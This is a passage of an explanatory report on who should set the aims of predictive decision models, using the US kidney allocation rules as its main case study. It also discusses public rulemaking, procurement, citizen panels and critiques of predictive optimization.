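Developers know most about the records and what a model can do with them. If they work for a company, the law usually lets the company choose its own aims. A textbook chapter, *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, explains that American governments often need a rational basis for their decisions, partly because people can't turn to a different government. Companies are often free to decide arbitrarily, on the theory that competitors with better methods will drive them out of the market. But people still expect good reasons for important decisions, and few would accept a lender that approved loans at random.

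Developers have no mandate to decide what a public policy means, though they often end up doing it when a law is vague. They may also prefer targets that are easy to predict, as some of the data scientists described earlier did.

The agency that buys the model is legally responsible for the programme, and its staff know the people it serves, but it may not know much about the model. It also has its own interests. Philadelphia's probation department, for example, changed its ratio of errors to keep its workload manageable.

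Legislators have the best claim to settle disputes about values, because voters can remove them. They can also bind companies as well as public bodies. But they can't examine every model, and they often reach agreement on a law by leaving its aim vague. They can leave the details to a regulator, which has more time and expertise but is further from the voters. For example, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau dropped its disparate-impact test in 2026, although most public comments opposed the change.

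Courts can protect people who keep losing votes, and they can overrule governments, as the EU's Court of Justice did on insurance prices. But a court hears only the disputes people bring and answers only the legal questions in them. The Loomis ruling, for example, left equal protection open because Loomis didn't raise it.

The people affected by a model have to live with its mistakes, and they may notice problems that nobody else would. Deciding who should speak for them is harder. In a public conversation with fellow researcher Rosenblat, David Robinson said that a patient who can attend a meeting on a Tuesday evening probably has more access to care and money than most. Affected people also disagree with each other, especially when a choice that helps one person harms another.

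### How Americans rewrote the rules for sharing kidneys

Each time a dead donor's kidney becomes available in the United States, an algorithm ranks the candidates for it. More than 100,000 Americans were waiting for a kidney when Robinson gave a talk about the algorithm. Robinson's *Voices in the Code* describes how patients, surgeons, data scientists, officials and advocates rewrote it between 2004 and 2014. People wrote most of its rules by hand, but it uses predictions of how long patients will live and kidneys will work, and its makers argued in public about what it should aim for.

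Doctors had faced a similar choice in the early 1960s, when Belding Scribner, a physician in Washington State, had four dialysis machines and far more patients than the machines could treat. Doctors judged which patients were medically suitable, and a committee of lay people chose among those patients. The committee seems to have favoured men who earned an income and had families to support. Robinson dislikes much about this process, but credits Scribner with admitting that choosing patients was an ethical decision that doctors shouldn't make alone.

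Later doctors were less open about these choices. After a new drug made transplants from strangers practical in the early 1980s, they gave kidneys largely to patients whose proteins matched the donor's, to reduce the risk of rejection. These proteins correlate with race, so matching tended to send kidneys to patients of the donor's race. African Americans had about three times the rate of kidney failure of white Americans, but they were not overrepresented among donors to nearly the same degree. The medical benefit of a partial match was uncertain. Robinson suspects that doctors relied on matching partly because it spared them from openly deciding who should come first.

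The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which makes the matching rules, now publishes its formulas and invites comments on changes. Patients, donors and their families must hold at least a quarter of the seats on its board. A separate organisation simulates proposed rules and reports each year on who gets transplants.

### Life-years against an equal chance

By 2003 the old rules for allocating donated kidneys were wasting some of the kidneys' benefit. Stanford HAI describes how kidneys from young donors could go to old people with few years to live, while young people got kidneys from old donors and later needed another transplant. One proposal was to maximise the total life-years that patients gained. A patient's gain was the predicted length of life with a transplant minus the predicted length without one.

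At a public meeting in Dallas in February 2007, Clive Grawe, a 54-year-old traffic engineer, objected to the proposal. He had an inherited disease that slowly destroys the kidneys, and his daughters had inherited it too. He had delayed his need for a transplant by looking after his health, but under the proposal he would be too old to rank highly by the time he needed one.

The simulation showed that this objection applied widely. Under the proposal, the share of transplants going to people in their twenties would triple, and the share going to people over 50 would fall by about half. The committees rejected the proposal.

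The next proposal would have given the best 20% of kidneys to the candidates likely to live longest and matched the other 80% by age, so that people in their fifties would mostly get kidneys from donors in their fifties. Everyone would have kept the same chance of getting a kidney. The network dropped this proposal too, because matching by age was discriminatory.

The rules that took effect in December 2014 kept the special treatment of the best 20% of kidneys and went back to relying mostly on waiting time for the rest. An invented example, which ignores blood type, distance and many other factors, shows the effect of this compromise. Two kidneys are available, one from the best 20% and one from the other 80%.

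| Candidate | Years on dialysis | Life-years gained from the better kidney | Life-years gained from the ordinary kidney |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, aged 25 | 1 | 20 | 14 |
| B, aged 45 | 3 | 12 | 10 |
| C, aged 65 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

Maximising life-years gives the better kidney to A and the ordinary one to B, for a total of 30 life-years. C gets nothing, despite having waited longest. Going by waiting time alone gives the better kidney to C and the ordinary one to B, for a total of 15. The compromise gives the better kidney to A, who is likely to live longest, and the ordinary one to C, for a total of 24. This recovers 9 of the 15 life-years that would be lost by going by waiting time alone, but B, who gets a kidney under both of the other rules, gets none.

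### What the debate achieved and what it missed

According to Robinson, the gap between racial groups in a candidate's monthly chance of a transplant narrowed greatly after 2014. He attributes this mainly to a change in how waiting time is counted, which had little to do with the long argument over age. The old rules counted from the day a patient joined the list, which favored people who saw a specialist early. The new rules count from the start of dialysis, even if the patient joined the list years later. Redefining this one feature seems to have done more for racial equality than the choice between broad objectives.

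Part of the early improvement was probably temporary, because people who had spent years on dialysis before joining the list got credit for all those years at once. The comparison also covers only people on the list, and many patients with poor access to care never join it.

In ten years of consultation on kidneys, the participants hardly discussed geography, although it affected people's chances more than any other factor that wasn't supposed to matter. The network offered organs first within local zones, and median waiting times for a kidney were more than twice as long in some groups of states as in others. In November 2017 Miriam Holman, a patient in New York City who needed a lung, sued because lungs from nearby New Jersey could go to people further away who were in the donor's zone. Less than a week later, under pressure from the courts, the network replaced the zones for lungs with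 circles around the donor's hospital.

Robinson describes the outcome as "earned, mutual acquiescence" rather than consensus, among participants whom the process had partly worn down. That may be as much as anyone can expect when the losers may die, but outsiders can't easily tell whether people accepted the compromise as fair or were just tired.

The setting was also unusually favourable. Dialysis patients spend about 12 hours a week in clinics, where they get to know the staff, and some activists were patients of the doctors who made the policy. Organs are not for sale, and people donate them only if they trust the system. Few applicants for loans or rent assistance have a comparable relationship with the people who choose the model.

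### The points-based plan

The network has since worked on another change, which it calls continuous distribution. Under the current rules, candidates fall into categories, and someone in a lower category can't overtake someone in a higher one. OPTN (2025) explains that the new approach would combine several facts about each patient into a composite score. This would remove the boundaries between categories, but somebody would have to decide how much each fact counts, as with the hospital that weighted predicted cost against predicted illness. OPTN's *Update on the Continuous Distribution of Kidneys, Winter 2025* (2025) invited comments on the kidney plan from January to March 2025.

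The kidney committee paused the plan in July 2025, according to November minutes from OPTN (2025). Also in July, the federal agency that oversees the network asked for changes to a separate kidney proposal before the public had commented on it. The committee was also reconsidering whether to match kidneys beyond the best 20% to patients by expected longevity, according to July minutes from OPTN (2025). Doing so would reopen part of the argument that the 2014 compromise had settled.

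Even an agreed rule protects people only if officials follow it. *Is Expedited Kidney Donation More Effective Than In-Sequence?* (Yu, 2026) reports that 4,595 kidneys went to patients outside the official order in 2024, at least ten times as many as in 2020. Organisations once left the order at a median of 393 places down the list, which suggests that they did so as a last resort for kidneys nobody wanted. The median later fell to 28. Hurrying can be justified, because a kidney deteriorates while doctors look for someone to accept it, but patients near the top of the list lose the place that the public process gave them.

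The Lung Transplant Foundation (2026), a patient group, also objects that the network advanced a lung policy decision in November 2025 despite the unanimous opposition of its own lung committee and without clearly telling patients. If that account is right, having experts and patients on committees gave them little power over this decision.

Without a comparable debate, a harmful rule may go unnoticed for longer. In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues describe a British algorithm that seems to prevent some younger patients from getting a liver, however ill they are, and attribute this to seemingly minor technical decisions. The American simulation of kidney transplants by age was an easy way to discover this sort of problem before a rule takes effect.

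### Making rules in public

Agencies can choose a model's objective and inputs through the procedure they already have for regulations. An American agency usually publishes a draft with its reasons, invites comments, answers the main criticisms and explains why it rejected the alternatives. A court can overturn the regulation if the agency ignored something important or reasoned illogically. Strandburg argues in *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools* that an agency should follow much the same process when it builds a model into its decisions.

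The agency would publish the outcome the model predicts, the construct that outcome stands for and the features the model uses. It would also state which judgements it leaves to staff and how they should combine the score with what else they know. A supporting record would describe the training data and test results. As with design publicity, none of this requires a readable model.

For the county's rent programme, the department might announce that the model will predict evictions filed in court. A tenants' group could object that many landlords force people out without going to court, and that the model would miss these families. The department would then have to change the target or explain why it was keeping it. This process wouldn't guarantee a good decision, but it would be better than a tenant discovering the problem after losing a home.

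The main weakness of public comment is that few people may take part, or only people with a commercial interest. Strandburg cites one study that found no comments from individual citizens on eight rules from two federal agencies. Another found that individuals sent between 72% and 99% of the comments in three proceedings, but in two of them nearly all of these were form letters. Advocacy groups can learn enough statistics to contribute, though small ones would struggle to keep up with every county's models. Strandburg suggests that they pool their money to hire experts.

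Commenters can also raise only the problems they think of. The doctors and data scientists behind the pneumonia model could have foreseen that asthma would distort its predictions, but they noticed only when they had a version they could read. Strandburg accepts that some complex models will therefore be unsuitable, no matter how much an agency publishes about them.

### Buying a policy

Many agencies buy a finished product and so never propose a rule. The law professors Deirdre Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger call this "procurement as policy". Purchasing rules are meant to get public bodies good value, so officials who use them to buy a predictive model may compare price and accuracy without noticing that the vendor has already chosen the target and how much weight to give each kind of error. Mulligan and Bamberger want agencies to recognise these as policy decisions, give reasons for them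 and buy systems whose built-in choices people can see and challenge.

Confidentiality agreements make this harder. Strandburg notes that some leave even the agency with little information about how the vendor built the model. She would let a vendor keep certain technical details secret and would protect the personal records in the training data, but would not allow secrecy about the target, the features or the test results.

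An agency has the most power over these choices before it signs the contract. It could choose what the model will predict and ask bidders to show their models' outputs for twenty invented families. It could also require separate counts of false alarms and misses for each group. After the agency has paid for the model and trained its staff, changing what the model predicts may mean starting again, and officials will be tempted to defend what they bought.

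The European Union's AI Act instead puts duties on the companies that supply "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, credit and public benefits. Suppliers must prepare technical documentation, including what the system is designed to optimise for and the reasons for key design choices. The Act originally set these duties to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses like these.

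This duty is useful because a supplier can't easily claim later that its model had no particular aim. But the documentation is mainly for regulators, so an applicant who gets a low score may never see it. The duty also leaves the choice of aim with the supplier. A company could write truthfully that its hiring model predicts how long people will stay in the job, and a candidate who thinks it should predict how well people do the work would have no more say than before.

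### Panels, votes and duties

Kasy (2026), in *The Means of Prediction and the Production Function of AI*, argues that the people affected by automated decisions should have a say over the objective, and that an election every few years is not enough. One of his suggestions is a panel whose members are chosen by lot, like a jury, and who meet regularly, learn about the issue and then decide. Another is to let everyone vote on each question or pass their vote to someone they trust, who could pass it on again.

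Choosing a panel by lot avoids favouring people with free time, provided that members are paid for theirs. A small panel may still leave out minorities. If a minority makes up 10% of the population, a random panel of 12 has a 28% chance of including none of its members. A panel of 100 will almost certainly include some, but it will be slower and more expensive. Organisers can also reserve places for particular groups, as the transplant network does on its board, but somebody then has to decide which groups deserve them. For a bail model, the candidates would include defendants, victims of crime and people who live near either.

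Scribner's committee shows the risk of asking a panel to choose between named patients. Its members seem to have preferred people whose lives they approved of. A panel that sets a general rule without knowing who will benefit has less opportunity to do this.

The political theorist Josh Simons, now a Labour member of the British Parliament, similarly argues that design choices in machine learning are political. In *A More Equal Future?*, Simons and Frankel (2022) imagine a social network that shows people the job advertisements they are most likely to click on. Women click more often on advertisements for lower-paid work, so the system shows them more of these advertisements and widens the pay gap. The most effective remedy is to use gender in the model, but the company's lawyers say American law forbids this. Simons and Frankel conclude that there may be no neutral option, and that a company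 that does nothing has chosen to let the gap grow.

That seems a little too strong for their own example, because the designer has more than two options. The company could show job advertisements at random, which would neither use gender nor copy the pattern of clicks. It would earn less, and people would see more jobs that don't interest them. This choice would still have winners and losers, so the broader point holds.

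Simons and Frankel propose "positive equality duties", which would require organisations to compare different designs and show that they had taken reasonable steps to advance equality between groups. The duties would be strictest where a decision affects basic needs such as housing or education, whether a company or a public body makes it. A website that recommends furniture could mostly be left alone. In *Algorithms for the People*, Simons also proposes that citizens help design and govern the largest online platforms (Boston Review, 2024).

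### Objections to democratic control

In *Against "Democratizing AI"*, the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich opposes the demand that more people take part directly in more decisions about AI. Participation takes a lot of time and money, and he doubts it is the right response to the injustices that lead people to ask for it. He would prefer to make existing government more democratic, especially the agencies that carry out policy.

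The time this takes is a serious problem. The kidney rules took a decade, and they govern a single algorithm that a whole country uses. A county with a dozen models can't hold a ten-year debate about each, and people who need help now would have to wait while it tried. But much of what made the kidney debate useful took far less time. The simulation by age gave everyone the same facts to argue about, and Grawe needed only one meeting to explain what was wrong with maximising life-years. Public rulemaking of the kind Strandburg describes also fits Himmelreich's preference for improving agencies, so the two sides may disagree more about the word "democratic" than about what agencies should do.

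A vote can also harm people who are always outnumbered. Suppose a new insurance formula would save each of 900 customers $10 a year and cost each of the other 100 an extra $500. A majority would vote for it, although the gains total $9,000 and the losses $50,000. Kasy (2024), in *The Political Economy of AI*, says that judging such a system means openly weighing one person's gain against another's loss. But a simple vote gives someone who saves $10 the same weight as someone who loses $500.

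Discussion may help, since the 900 might change their minds after meeting some of the 100, but it would be unwise to depend on that. Minorities also need rights that a majority can't vote away, which is one reason to keep courts involved. A duty like the one Simons and Frankel propose would limit what a panel could decide. Supporters should admit that such limits take some power away from the public.

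Another objection is that the argument has little to do with AI. A bank that uses a paper form to refuse loans also pursues its own aims at other people's expense. If the real complaint is that large companies have too much power, a law about predictive models looks like an odd remedy. Much of this objection is right. Boston Review makes a related point about public bodies. It criticises Simons for comparing a child-protection model with an imaginary, empathetic caseworker. Real caseworkers vary in patience and fairness, and some families have had terrible experiences with them, so keeping the old system is as political a choice as replacing it.

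Legislators would do better to require agencies to state and defend a programme's aim whether or not it uses a model. If an agency has to consult the public only when it uses a model, it can avoid consultation by leaving decisions to staff whose aims nobody has examined. Models still make a practical difference, because an exact objective gives the public something definite to argue about.

### Leaving companies' aims to the market

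Defenders of markets would say that private firms should choose their own objectives. If a firm chooses badly, its owners lose money and its customers can go elsewhere. A lender with a poor model will turn away people who would have repaid, and a rival can profit by lending to them. Different firms can also try different aims, which a single public decision would prevent.

This argument works well for film recommendations and many loans, but less well when the firm profits from what people object to. A health insurer gains by avoiding customers who are likely to become ill, and a rival that accepted them at the same price would lose money. Competition therefore pushes every insurer to avoid them.

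Customers can't protect themselves by keeping their own data private. Kasy gives the example of an insurer that uses volunteers' medical records to learn how to predict a disease from publicly available facts. The volunteers' privacy may be fully protected, because the insurer learns only the general pattern and can't tell who contributed. But it can use the pattern to refuse everyone who seems likely to have the disease, including people who shared nothing.

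Some laws already take a middle course, letting a lender decide whether to pursue profit or growth but restricting its use of race and sex. A legislature could restrict what firms predict in the same way, for example by forbidding health insurers to select customers by predicted illness, without choosing an objective for every firm. This would need far less participation than a permanent panel and would address some of the worst cases.

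A reasonable arrangement for public programmes would have elected bodies, or agencies accountable to them, choose the target and decide which features are off limits. Developers would supply several workable versions of the model and show how each would affect particular people. Those people, or a panel that includes them, should see the examples before anyone decides. Courts would check that the agency gave honest reasons and respected people's rights. A model that decides who goes to jail should go through all of these steps, while one that schedules road repairs probably needs only a published explanation and an address for complaints.

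### Deciding without predicting individuals

All these proposals assume that somebody should choose a target. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) argue that some decisions should not depend on predicting individuals. They use "predictive optimization" to describe systems that predict a person's future with machine learning and then make decisions about that person based on the prediction. They found 47 examples and examined eight in detail, including COMPAS, Allegheny County's child-protection model and the hospital algorithm that predicted cost.

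They identify seven recurring flaws. This report has already discussed several, including targets that measure the wrong thing, errors that fall unequally on different groups, and predictions that don't show which action would help. Models may also fail when they are used in a new place. One risk tool for defendants used data from 300 American jurisdictions. In some places that adopted it, violent reoffending was less than a tenth as common as in the data, so the tool led to too many people being detained.

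Some outcomes are also hard to predict with any method. A company that sold hospitals a model for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, claimed it would rank a patient with sepsis above one without it 76% to 83% of the time. A later study found that it did so 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Another flaw is that people may be unable to appeal decisions effectively. Dutch authorities used an algorithm to detect welfare fraud and wrongly accused about 30,000 parents, many of them because of incorrect data. The parents had no effective way to challenge the accusations. A proper appeal needs staff who can review each case, and paying them uses up much of the money that automation was supposed to save.

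Wang and colleagues also cite the life-years proposal for kidneys as an example of a bad incentive, because patients whose kidneys failed sooner would have had a better chance of a transplant. Few people seem likely to ruin their kidneys for this reason. Grawe's complaint that the rule would penalise people who had taken care of themselves seems stronger, and it holds even if nobody changes their behaviour.

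"Against Predictive Optimization" concludes that systems that make decisions about people by predicting their behaviour are illegitimate by default, and that the developer should have to show how a particular system avoids the flaws. A system that can be justified this way could still be used. This rule moves the burden of proof from rejected applicants, who have little information, to organisations that have plenty. Its weakness is that the alternatives have flaws too. Caseworkers also predict what families will do, often badly, and letting them continue without justifying their methods favours existing practice.

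Sometimes an agency can avoid the problem by helping everyone. A college that offers tutoring to all its students doesn't need to predict which of them will drop out. It could also let students ask for help, or use a current fact, such as a failed exam, to decide whom to help. All of these options still involve values, but a student can understand and dispute a failed exam more easily than a forecast.

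There are too few kidneys for everyone, so refusing to predict survival means losing years of life that the transplants could have provided. In the example of three candidates, going by waiting time alone would lose half of the possible life-years. The 2014 rules accept some of this loss by using predicted survival mainly for the best kidneys, and the network had to defend even this limited use to the people it would move down the list.
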